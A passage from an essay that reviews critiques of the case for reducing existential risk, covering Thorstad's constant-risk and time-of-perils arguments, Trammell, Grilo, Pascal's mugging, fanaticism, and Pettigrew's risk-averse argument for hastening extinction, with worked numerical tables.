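In his paper on moral mathematics, Thorstad applies this reasoning to some of the best-known calculations in the field. He finds that they fail to distinguish the risk in one century from the risk over all centuries, leave out other dangers, and assume too many future people.

Bostrom's estimate that cutting existential risk by one in 100 million would save 100 million lives is an example of the confusion about time. It is correct only if the cut applies to cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point in the next billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long at a constant risk, humanity would need a risk below about 1.8 in a million per century, around 100,000 times lower than the pessimist's 20%. This seemingly tiny cut therefore requires an enormous improvement, sustained for ten million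 centuries. If we lower only our own century's risk by one in 100 million, we save 50 lives, assuming Bostrom's population of a billion and a risk of 20% in each century.

We can't control the risk in most of those later centuries. Suppose the goal is an average risk of one in a million per century, and the risk in our own century is one in ten. About 100,000 later centuries would need to have no risk at all to bring the average down to that goal. Each generation would have to make sacrifices to reduce its own risk while others got most of the benefit, and no generation can punish its successors for being careless.

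The second correction concerns background risk, meaning all the dangers that a programme does not touch. Millett and Snyder-Beattie left these out when they costed their $250 billion health programme, which would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its level. Let *b* be that risk per century and *r* the total risk from all causes. With ten billion people alive at any time, a century holds 10¹² years of life, and cutting *b* for one century adds

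10¹² × 0.01*b*/*r*

years of life in expectation. If the programme somehow cut *b* in every future century, the gain would be roughly 1/*r* times larger. The table compares the original costs per life-year with the costs at a total risk of 20%. (Thorstad enters the survey's lower estimate of *b* as 0.5%. The table uses the original 0.05%, which makes the highest costs in the first row ten times larger than his.)

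| Basis of the estimate | Original cost | If the cut lasts for ever | If the cut lasts one century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Virus research | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Past attacks and wars | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

The last column is the natural comparison, because the $250 billion pays for a century of protection. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities add a year of life for about $100, and only the lowest figure in that column comes close. Much of the column still meets the $100,000 standard that rich countries apply to their own health services. The results also depend heavily on pessimism about the total risk. If that risk is 1% per century, the estimate from past attacks and wars falls to between $1,800 and $5,000.

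Thorstad argues that population estimates also need correcting, because longtermists usually ask how many people a region could support, while demographers ask how many are likely to be born. He applies background risk to the large futures in Newberry's report. If *r* is 20%, the number of people who might live on Earth falls from 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁰, and the number in a settled solar system falls from 10²⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁹. With 4 × 10¹⁹ people, the asteroid search would still save more than ten lives per $100. High risk alone therefore does not make *N* small, and the argument also has to rule out an enormous population.

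Thorstad generously spreads people evenly over time, as if the solar system were already full. That population would be smaller in expectation if we counted the time needed to fill it, because humanity might go extinct first. If filling the solar system took ten centuries, with a 20% risk of extinction in each, the search would still save more than one life per $100, but if it took thirty, bednets would save more lives for the same money.

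Thorstad also doubts that people would fill the available space. Birth rates have fallen below two children per woman in most rich countries, and demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Thorstad doubts that groups with large families will reverse the decline, because fertility is falling fast even in the groups where it is highest. He also doubts that technology will reverse it by making raising children easier, because washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop the fall.

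It seems rash to assume that any birth rate will last for thousands of years. A population that kept shrinking would also eventually die out, which by the usual definition would be an existential catastrophe, though a slow one. The projection therefore implies a further danger to work on as well as a smaller *N*. Thorstad recognises this, and suggests that raising the number of future people might matter far more than protecting a small future population from disaster. He also suggests that large populations of conscious machines, if they are possible, might be much more inclined to expand than we are.

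Thorstad then grants nearly everything a technological optimist could want and changes one assumption in Tarsney's model. Tarsney assumed that settlers would spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad supposes that each new colony takes a thousand years to become crowded before its people move on to the next star, about five light years away, which slows the expansion to a two-hundredth of the speed of light. Research on existential risk then beats Tarsney's health programmes only if the risk of extinction is below 0.145% per century, rather than below 1.34%.

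### Growth and lasting protection

A defender can object that the Simple Model assumes every century is worth the same as this one. Future centuries may hold more people with better lives, so Thorstad tries several rates of growth. Counting this century as the first, the tenth is worth ten times as much as this one with linear growth, a hundred times as much with quadratic growth, and a thousand times as much with cubic growth, which might happen if humanity spread through space in all directions. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth *fv*/*r* with linear growth, *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*² with quadratic growth, and *fv*(*r*² − 6*r* + 6)/*r*³ with cubic growth. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like our own.

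| Growth in value | *r* = 20% | *r* = 2% | *r* = 0.2% | *r* = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth raises the payoff from reducing risk, and raises it far more when the risk is low. Its benefits come late, and at a risk of 20% per century humanity has only about a one in ten chance of lasting ten centuries. Moving from no growth to cubic growth multiplies the payoff by about 600 if the risk is 20% per century and by 750 billion if it is 0.02%. The cubic figures assume that the expansion starts now, and any delay reduces them.

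Exponential growth would change this conclusion. At a risk of 20%, the sum becomes infinite if value grows by at least 25% per century for ever, or only about 0.2% a year. Thorstad thinks nobody should expect such sustained growth. If income per person grew at 2.1% a year from today's level, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, and no economist projects this. Wellbeing also need not grow as fast as income. Thorstad observes that Elon Musk is over a million times richer than he is but presumably not a million times better off.

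Perhaps we could found something that protects humanity for longer than a century. An institution that removed all risk for the next ten centuries would gain ten centuries' worth of value on the Simple Model, which is good but hardly astronomical. An action that cut the risk by a fraction *f* in every century to come would be worth

*f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*.

If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by one tenth gains five-ninths of a century. Permanently cutting it by nine-tenths, to 2%, gains 45 centuries, because the value of the future rises from four centuries to 49. The formula has no upper limit, because as *f* approaches one the risk approaches zero and the future becomes endless. But almost all of that value comes from the last small step towards perfect safety, and Thorstad knows of no proposal that could achieve it.

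### The time of perils

The pessimist's better option is to deny that the danger will last. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations discover technologies powerful enough to destroy them. Some learn to control these technologies and reach safety, while others perish. The time of perils hypothesis applies this idea to humanity. On this view, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries.

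Let *k* be the number of perilous centuries, each with risk *r*, and let *s* be the much lower risk in every century afterwards. A world that has reached safety is worth V_SAFE = *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ] + *r*(1 − *r*)ᵏ⁻¹ × *f* × V_SAFE.

The part before the plus sign can never exceed *fv*, so the rest has to supply any astronomical value. It multiplies the fall in this century's risk, *f* × *r*, by the chance of surviving the remaining perilous centuries and by the value of the safe world beyond them. Suppose *r* is 20%, the peril lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 999, or about 16 centuries. (The prose of Thorstad's draft gives 160 for this case, but his formula and his table both give 16.) His other results, again for a cut of one tenth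 and in centuries like ours, are these:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Lowering the risk for one century gains much only if the perilous period is short and the risk after it is very low. Thorstad compares two people who both face a 20% chance of dying each day. One faces it only for a weekend and should do a great deal to survive. The other faces it for a year and has almost no chance of surviving, so she would do better to enjoy the days she has.

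His table stops at a risk of 0.01% per century, which is still far from safe on the timescales Bostrom has in mind. At that level, humanity would expect to last about a million years. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after two perilous centuries, the same cut would be worth 16,000 centuries. With the population steady at ten billion, the asteroid search would match bednets only if the later risk were even lower, about one in 11 million per century.

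### Reasons to expect safer times

Pessimists usually think the risk is high because technology has made us powerful. But technology will keep improving, and Thorstad points out that this would seem to make later centuries more dangerous than ours. Pessimists have to explain why it won't.

Sagan's answer was wisdom, and Ord develops it by treating humanity as a single young agent that may acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity as it grows up. Thorstad finds the idea too vague to support a fall in risk of several orders of magnitude. Unity, for example, would lead governments to care about everyone's survival instead of only their own citizens'. But China and India each already contain over 15% of the world's people, and even the government of a country with 5% would care about only twenty times as many people as before. If the risk fell in the same proportion, it would go from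 20% to 1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth at most 1.6 centuries, if the peril lasted two centuries. Voters would also probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

This assumes that safety rises in proportion to concern, which may be too pessimistic. A small rise in concern might be enough for governments to pass a treaty or ban a weapon, which could remove most of a particular danger. But neither Sagan nor Ord shows that such changes would cover nearly every danger and last for a million years.

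Others argue that settling space would lower the risk, because one disaster could not easily kill everyone if people lived on many planets. Thorstad agrees that this would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at only one in 10,000 this century. Most of Ord's one in six comes from artificial intelligence and engineered diseases, and "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would hardly stop a hostile machine that had conquered the Earth. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but we won't have those for many millennia, and by then the period of high risk would have lasted too long for lowering the risk this century to gain much.

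How much protection many settlements provide depends on whether their fates are independent. If ten settlements each had a separate 20% chance of being destroyed in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million. A settlement on Mars might escape a plague that spread naturally on Earth, because it would probably have airlocks and months of notice before any infected ship arrived. But the settlements' fates would no longer be independent if an enemy set out to kill everyone, which is the kind of danger pessimists fear most.

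### Buying safety with growth

Thorstad considers an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner to be among the best arguments for the time of perils. In this model, some workers produce goods to consume and others produce safety. Consumption *C* and safety *H* each depend on the number of workers in that sector and on its technology. The risk at any time is proportional to

*C*^ε × *H*^−β,

so it rises with consumption at a rate set by ε and falls with safety at a rate set by β. As people grow richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose by dying. A society that allocates its workers in the best way therefore moves more and more of them into safety. The risk may rise for some centuries, but eventually it falls exponentially towards zero. Economists call a rise followed by a fall of this kind a Kuznets curve, and some have found one for pollution.

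A risk that keeps falling fast enough gives humanity a real chance of surviving indefinitely. If it started at 20% and halved every century, the chance would be about 65%. If it fell by only a hundredth of its level each century, the chance would be less than one in a billion. Aschenbrenner's result therefore holds only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough and consumption does not raise the risk much faster than safety work lowers it.

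Thorstad objects that pessimists are worried about advancing technology rather than rising consumption. Burning more fuel warms the climate, but engineered diseases become more dangerous because biology advances, whether or not anyone consumes more. In the model, technology is an input to both sectors, so results about consumption may not carry over to technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous. Extra workers could do little about a large asteroid without new technology, beyond storing food, and Ord thinks the danger of misusing deflection technology outweighs the benefit of developing it. The model also describes a society that allocates its resources in the best way, while pessimists complain that governments spend far too little on safety.

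These objections weaken the model as a prediction, but part of its reasoning still holds. Rich people spend more than poor people to avoid death, and they would presumably want protection from engineered diseases as well as from pollution. But we cannot learn from the model whether protection will improve faster than the means of attack.

### A peril that AI might end

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside an argument that many pessimists would put first, which is that advanced artificial intelligence might bring civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other existential risk. Bostrom suggested this in *Superintelligence* (2014). Thorstad says that it raises too many conceptual and empirical questions for one paper. That is fair, but the omission limits his conclusion, since Ord thinks artificial intelligence accounts for well over half of this century's risk. For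 someone who agrees with Ord, artificial intelligence is both the largest danger and the most promising way out of danger.

There is also some reason to think this danger comes only once. If people build machines far more capable than themselves and keep them under control, a later rogue machine would have to overcome the earlier ones, which would have a head start. The risk would then fall sharply after the transition, even if nobody became wiser or left the Earth. But a power able to suppress every danger for millions of years could also suppress everyone who objected to it. If it served a tyrant, the result would itself be an existential catastrophe. The argument therefore depends on an outcome that is both very stable and good, and nobody has shown how likely that is.

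### Which worlds get saved

The calculations so far have treated the level of risk as known. When it isn't, multiplying averages can greatly overstate the value of reducing it. Suppose we think our world is equally likely to be fragile, with a 20% risk every century, or sturdy, with a risk of one in a million every century. On average, this century's risk is about 10% and the future, if we survive, is worth about 500,000 centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth lowers it by one percentage point, so it seems to be worth 5,000 centuries. But in the Simple Model such a cut is worth a tenth of a century in either world, so this estimate is 50,000 times too high. The error arises because nearly all the catastrophes prevented would have happened in the fragile world, where another would soon have followed. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the risk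 and the number of lives at stake separately, although riskier futures contain fewer lives.

Trammell, in *Which World Gets Saved*, extends the point from how long the future lasts to how good it is. We should ask what the future would be like given that we had just averted a particular catastrophe, since it may differ from the average future. He imagines two hypotheses about human psychology, one on which violence keeps declining until it disappears, and another on which rage and cruelty always return and the long-term future contains more bad than good. An asteroid is equally likely to strike either kind of world, but a nuclear war is more likely in the violent one. People who prevent nuclear wars may therefore save violent worlds more often than peaceful ones.

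An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the world has an 80% chance of being peaceful, with a future worth 100, and a 20% chance of being violent, with a future worth −50. Stopping an asteroid then gains us 70 on average in the long run. If nuclear war is ten times more likely in the violent world, about 71% of the wars we prevent would have happened there, and the average future we save is worth about −7. This calculation leaves out the billions of people alive now whom the war would kill. Their deaths are a strong reason to prevent it, whatever we think about the long run.

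Readers of Trammell's essay raised two good objections. First, nuclear war could start by accident in many ways, and a false alarm reveals little about whether people are cruel. Second, human behaviour depends on circumstances, so a leader's readiness to start a war this century is weak evidence of how people will behave in a thousand years. Trammell accepted that, because of accidents, preventing nuclear war might differ little from deflecting asteroids. His point is more useful for comparing risks than for arguing that we should stop reducing them.

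Grilo (2024) raises a more sweeping doubt in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* He first reproduces the usual calculation, in which the expected future holds 1.4 × 10⁵² lives and reducing existential risk saves about 3 × 10³⁹ lives per dollar. This assumes that reducing the near-term risk of extinction makes vast futures proportionally more likely. Grilo thinks it mainly makes slightly better futures more likely, such as one where the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. If a pen disappears from your desk while you are out for ten minutes, he says, you should look around the house before you consider places as far away as light could have travelled in that time. He expects an action's effect on the probability of a future to shrink so quickly as the future's value increases that vast futures add practically nothing to the action's expected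 benefit.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Grilo that saving someone from dying in a particular minute usually adds far more than a minute to her life, unless she is still in danger and you have only delayed her death by moments. Another commenter described a healthy 22-year-old castaway who must cross the sea on a raft to reach safety. If she survives the week's voyage, she will probably live for decades, and she is very unlikely to live just one more year.

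The reply seems right about what happens when an action prevents extinction. A vaccine that stops a deadly disease does not make humanity die out the following year. Grilo assumes a smooth decline, which fits survival poorly, because a world that has just avoided extinction has the same prospects as any other world with the same dangers. But those dangers may be severe, and then the exception applies, so Grilo's doubt is reasonable to the extent that Thorstad is right about constant risk. Grilo is also right to ask defenders for evidence of interventions with permanent effects, since people have usually guessed how far a cut in near-term risk raises the value of the whole future.

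### How likely a safe future has to be

When we were unsure only whether the risk was high for ever or low for ever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth was worth a tenth of a century either way. The cut can be worth far more if the risk might fall later. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% for ever, and a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million after two centuries. The same cut is worth 16,000 centuries in the second case, so its expected value is about 160 centuries. If the second case has only a one in a thousand chance, the expected value is still about 16 centuries. The second case adds less than a tenth of a century only if its probability is below about one in 160,000.

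Thorstad's arguments don't justify that much confidence. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he called the hypothesis "probably false", and in the later version he calls it a questionable assumption. He shows that wisdom, growth and space settlement give no firm reason to expect safety soon. But a poorly supported hypothesis can still have a probability of several per cent, particularly when he has set aside the argument from artificial intelligence.

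History also gives the hypothesis some initial plausibility. Our species has lasted about 3,000 centuries. If the risk had been even 1% in each of them, our chance of surviving this long would have been less than one in a trillion, so the risk must usually have been much lower. If it is 20% now, something has changed, and unusual dangers sometimes pass. But this one may not pass, because the knowledge of how to build a weapon tends to remain, and earlier centuries were safe partly because nobody had it. Even if the risk returned to its old level, it would have to stay there for a very long time for the gain to be astronomical.

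The pessimist can therefore defend the astronomical value thesis without showing that we probably live in a time of perils. She needs only a modest chance that we do, together with a small chance that the risk afterwards is extremely low. But nearly all the value of cutting the risk now would then come from a future that she may think unlikely, so she must be willing to base what she does today on that possibility.

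## Whether a very small chance of success is reason enough

Defenders of the argument often multiply a small probability by an enormous number. The pessimist who relies on a slim chance of lasting safety does this, and so does anyone who accepts that a fall in risk of 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ per $100 is enough to match bednets. Suppose somebody proved that a programme lowers existential risk by slightly more than that. Many people would still buy the nets, because the programme will almost certainly achieve nothing. They would be disputing premise 5, that we should rank our options by expected value, rather than the premise about means, since Δp is positive.

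Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as the claim that for any probability above zero, however small, and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* so large that getting *V* with that probability is better than getting *v* for certain. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, extends the claim to losses, so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

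People who rank options by expected value and put no limit on how much value the future could hold have to accept fanaticism. The case for reducing existential risk needs only the weaker claim that the probabilities involved are large enough to count. Someone could refuse a gamble with a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success and still take one with a one in a million chance of saving humanity.

### Two muggings

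In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and has to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. This Pascal maximises expected value and considers a thousand happy days exactly a thousand times as good as one. The mugger first promises to come back tomorrow with double the money and, when Pascal declines, with ten times the money. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at one in a thousand, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money. Pascal refuses again because he doubts that the mugger has that much.

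The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them, and would use them to keep any promise, at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The promise is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, which is more than the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands the wallet over.

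Pascal's earlier refusal was sound. A larger promise is usually less credible, and if its probability falls at least as fast as the reward rises, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Pascal's mistake may have been to give the same probability to every promise the mugger could make. But it is hard to show that a reasonable person's probabilities must always fall that fast.

Bostrom acknowledged the difficulty in his 2013 paper. In an endnote to the passage about "even the tiniest reduction" in risk, he mentioned important unresolved issues about infinite values and extremely small chances, then set them aside.

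In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour moves the scene to a pub and uses Bostrom's own estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives. A stranger tells one of Pascal's descendants that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will kill everyone. The stranger says the brewery that makes the pub's beer is developing the only vaccine but needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so the descendant should buy the stranger a pint. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance of being real and, if it is, the brewery story a one in a million chance of being true. The combined probability is one in a quadrillion, so with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

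Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance humanity will die out later anyway. The mugger divides his estimate by a hundred, which leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days. (He says 200, but he also says that a life has about 20,000 days.) Spending the same £2 on bednets would save less than a thousandth of a life, so Pascal buys the beer. He should have pressed the objection further. If Thorstad's pessimist is right that the risk stays at 20% per century, *N* is about 50 billion, the pint saves 0.00005 lives, and the nets are better.

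The mugger then warns Pascal that everything he does will affect the risk. Driving to one supermarket takes him past a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the other supermarket's bright orange packaging might put some future leader in a bad temper. The mugger agrees that we can invent such stories about either shop, but says they are unlikely to be *exactly* equally probable, and the slightest difference is enough to decide the choice for someone who maximises expected value.

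### Ignoring very small chances

An obvious defence is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosophers Nick Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) have defended versions of it. Wilkinson discusses an argument from each of them.

Smith points out that nobody can calculate probabilities to unlimited precision. Everyone agrees that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. A rule that people can follow has to allow some margin of error, so we may also ignore outcomes whose probability is within that margin of zero. Wilkinson answers that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore anything below one in a million, we may ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything. He adds that Smith seems to prefer a threshold that varies between choices, which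 need not rule out fanaticism.

Monton argues that maximising expected value works well for someone who faces the same gamble many times, because the wins and losses average out, but that we live only once, and nobody lives long enough to expect a one in a quadrillion gamble to pay off. Wilkinson thinks this is a good reason for caution about one's own life but a weaker one in ethics, since how the world goes depends on the choices of countless people. If they all maximise expected value, some of the long shots will succeed.

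How well this reply works depends on how small each person's chance of success is. If ten million people each have an independent one in ten million chance of preventing a disaster, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If all eight billion people each have a one in a quadrillion chance, the probability that anyone succeeds is only about 1 in 125,000. So the reply supports precautions against unlikely disasters much better than it supports paying the mugger.

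Wilkinson also doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in a hundred chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These findings discredit treating 1% as zero, but they are weaker evidence against our intuitions about one in a quadrillion, because nobody has enough experience with such small chances for an experiment to show that their intuitions are wrong.

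A threshold is also hard to define. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, consider an even chance of ten more years of happy life. We can describe this as one outcome with a probability of one half, or as an immense number of slightly different lives, each less likely than any threshold we choose. If we describe it the second way, we would ignore all of those lives. They propose a better rule, called tail discounting, though they do not accept it. Under this rule, we arrange the outcomes from worst to best, set aside the extreme ends whose total probability is below the threshold, and use those ends only to break ties.

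Even a good rule of this kind may not help the critic. According to a summary of her working paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities would protect us from the mugger, but that longtermism can survive it. To see how this could be true, suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, a programme would lower it by one in a million, and we ignore outcomes with a probability below one in 10,000. Extinction has about a 10% chance with or without the programme, so we can't ignore it, and the one-in-a-million reduction counts in full.

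However, the rule would reduce *N*. If we think humanity has a one in a million chance of filling the solar system with 10²⁷ people, that possibility alone adds 10²¹ to *N*, and the rule removes it. We might be left with the 10¹⁴ people of an ordinary future on Earth. Completing the asteroid search would then do much less good than bednets, but if Greaves and MacAskill are right about artificial intelligence, spending on that would still save 100 lives per $100.

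### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas call fanaticism "recklessness" and show how much we have to give up to avoid it. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 0.999. When you accept, he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and he keeps making such offers for an hour.

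| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

The argument has three steps:

1. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only a thousandth of its level, so each ticket is better than the one before.
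2. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
3. So the last ticket is better than the first, although whoever holds it will almost certainly die that night.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the first two steps. Beckstead and Thomas call rejecting the first step timidity. A timid person eventually turns down a trade that barely lowers the probability, however many years the devil adds. Rejecting the second step means accepting that "better than" doesn't put options in a consistent order.

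The natural reason for timidity is that value has an upper limit. Perhaps the millionth year of a life adds less value than the first, and the life's total value can never exceed some maximum. A limit is harder to believe in when we are saving people, since the last person we rescue has as much to lose as the first.

Timidity also leads to odd conclusions about rescues. Suppose a raffle gives us a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We could replace the prize with one that saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 the other 1%. That seems much better, because if we won, we would almost certainly save ten times as many people, and at worst one fewer. A second change raises the usual prize to 100,000 lives and lowers the number saved in a failure to 998. After a thousand such changes, we have a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and a failure saves nobody. Each change seemed like an improvement,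 yet a timid person might say that a 9.9% chance of saving lives, however many, is no better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000.

Another problem with an upper limit on value is that other galaxies may already contain so much value that the total is close to the limit. Rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would then add almost nothing. It seems absurd that we would need to know what other galaxies contain before deciding whether to help.

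These are serious problems, but Beckstead and Thomas think recklessness has serious problems too. A reckless person prefers any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. Wilkinson imagines a donor who could spend $2,000 on bednets and save one life for certain. She could instead fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, which might allow infinitely many happy minds to exist in the distant future. If she accepts fanaticism, she should fund the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

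This matters to anyone who defends work on existential risk by accepting fanaticism. Even 10²⁴ is finite, so a project that offers any extra chance of an infinite future would take priority. Preventing extinction might still be the best way to keep such a future possible, but a defender would have to show that, and estimates of lives saved per $100 would not be enough.

Wilkinson concedes that some readers will find it easier to reject one of the devil's trades than to accept fanaticism. These readers don't have to reject every programme with a small chance of success. They must refuse a trade at some point, but the paradox doesn't show whether they should stop at a chance of one in a thousand or one in a quadrillion.

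### A cautious rule that favours extinction

Some people would give up a little expected value to be safer from the worst outcomes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, applies this attitude to humanity's future, using Lara Buchak's theory. An outcome's weight is the probability of doing at least that well, raised to a power *k*, minus the probability of doing better, raised to the same power. If *k* is 1, the weights are the probabilities. A larger *k* gives bad outcomes more weight and good ones less. If *k* is 1.5, a birdwatcher would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

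Pettigrew imagines four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life. The last column shows the weights when *k* is 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | about 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

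A donation to the "Happy Future Fund" lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 and raises the chances of the other three futures in proportion. (Pettigrew writes one in ten thousand, but his tables use the smaller figure.) The donation's expected value is about a billion years of extremely happy life, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But when *k* is 1.5, the miserable future has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so making both more likely does harm. A donor this cautious should instead support the "Quiet End Foundation", which works for a painless end to humanity.

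Pettigrew suggests that this might apply even to people who don't mind risk. He thinks the leader of eight roped climbers should turn back if she knows that three of them would rather do so than risk serious injury. When our choices could harm other people, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them, and most people are cautious. He doesn't say whether we should accept the conclusion or reject one of the assumptions.

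The result depends on small differences in the numbers. The cautious donor switches back to the Happy Future Fund if *k* is 1.4 instead of 1.5, or if the chance of the miserable future is one in 25 million instead of one in ten million, and nobody can estimate that probability so precisely. Pettigrew finds that other changes have less effect. Great art and science might make the happy future more valuable without making the miserable one worse, but if *k* is 1.6, even an eightfold increase in the happy future's value would not change the verdict.

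This kind of risk aversion doesn't avoid relying on tiny probabilities either. The case for the Quiet End Foundation depends on a one in ten million chance of misery, so someone who ignored chances below one in a million would go back to supporting the Happy Future Fund. Beckstead and Thomas observe that Buchak's theory still leads to recklessness unless value has an upper limit. Raising a small probability to a power makes it smaller, but a large enough payoff can always make up for that.

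### Chances that nobody can rule out

The mugger's offer seems wrong partly because Pascal has no evidence for it. When Pascal says "one in a quadrillion", he means little more than that he can't rule the story out. Had he said one in 10³⁰ instead, the pint's expected benefit would have been a hundred-trillionth of a life. He also has no good reason to think the pint is more likely to prevent a plague than to cause one, so he could just as reasonably give a range of probabilities, some of which imply that the pint does net harm.

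The chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres across will hit the Earth this century is estimated at 1 in 150 million, and further observations could show that figure to be wrong. A probability can be very small and still be well supported, like the chance of winning a fair lottery with a quadrillion tickets. Someone who objects only to poorly supported probabilities would have no problem with that one, but someone who objects to small probabilities would. Most work on existential risk relies on both well-supported and poorly supported numbers. The case for the asteroid search, for example, combines a well-supported chance of an impact with a guess about how much a warning would help.

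Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had described a way to do this. He argued that we should use the rule Thorstad applied to forecasts to combine any estimate of how much good an action does with a prior, which is what we believed before we saw the estimate.

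Suppose our prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody then estimates that an action does 1,000 units of good, with a typical error of 1,000. We should expect it to do

1,000 / (1 + 1,000²/1²) ≈ 0.001.

An estimate of a million with a typical error of a million shrinks to 0.000001. If the error grows in proportion to the claim, the mugger's offer becomes less attractive as he promises more.

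Critics object that the bell curve makes extreme effects too improbable. It gives an effect of 1,000 or more a probability below one in 10 to the power of 217,000, and no experience of charity could justify such confidence. Projects differ enormously in what they achieve. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, the original asteroid survey reduced risk about 1,800 times as much per dollar as finishing it would. A prior with fatter tails, which makes extreme effects more probable, gives very different answers. The last column below uses such a prior, the Cauchy distribution, centred on zero with a scale of 1.

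| Estimate | Typical error | Expected effect, bell curve | Expected effect, fat tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | about 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | about 980 |

With either prior, we should largely dismiss an estimate whose error is as large as the estimate itself. If the estimate is accurate to within about 10%, we would rightly accept nearly all of it with a fat-tailed prior, but still dismiss almost all of it with a bell curve.

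The result also depends on which quantity we adjust. Karnofsky adjusts an estimate of the total good an action does, which here is *w* × *N* × Δp. If we adjust only Δp and then multiply by 10²⁴, the expected number of lives may still be huge, even after a severe reduction. A defender can argue that astronomy independently supports a large *N*, so we shouldn't start from a prior based on ordinary charities. That is a fair reply about *N*, but, as in the mugger's case, we still have no evidence of how the particular action affects the outcome.

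### One donor and a whole society

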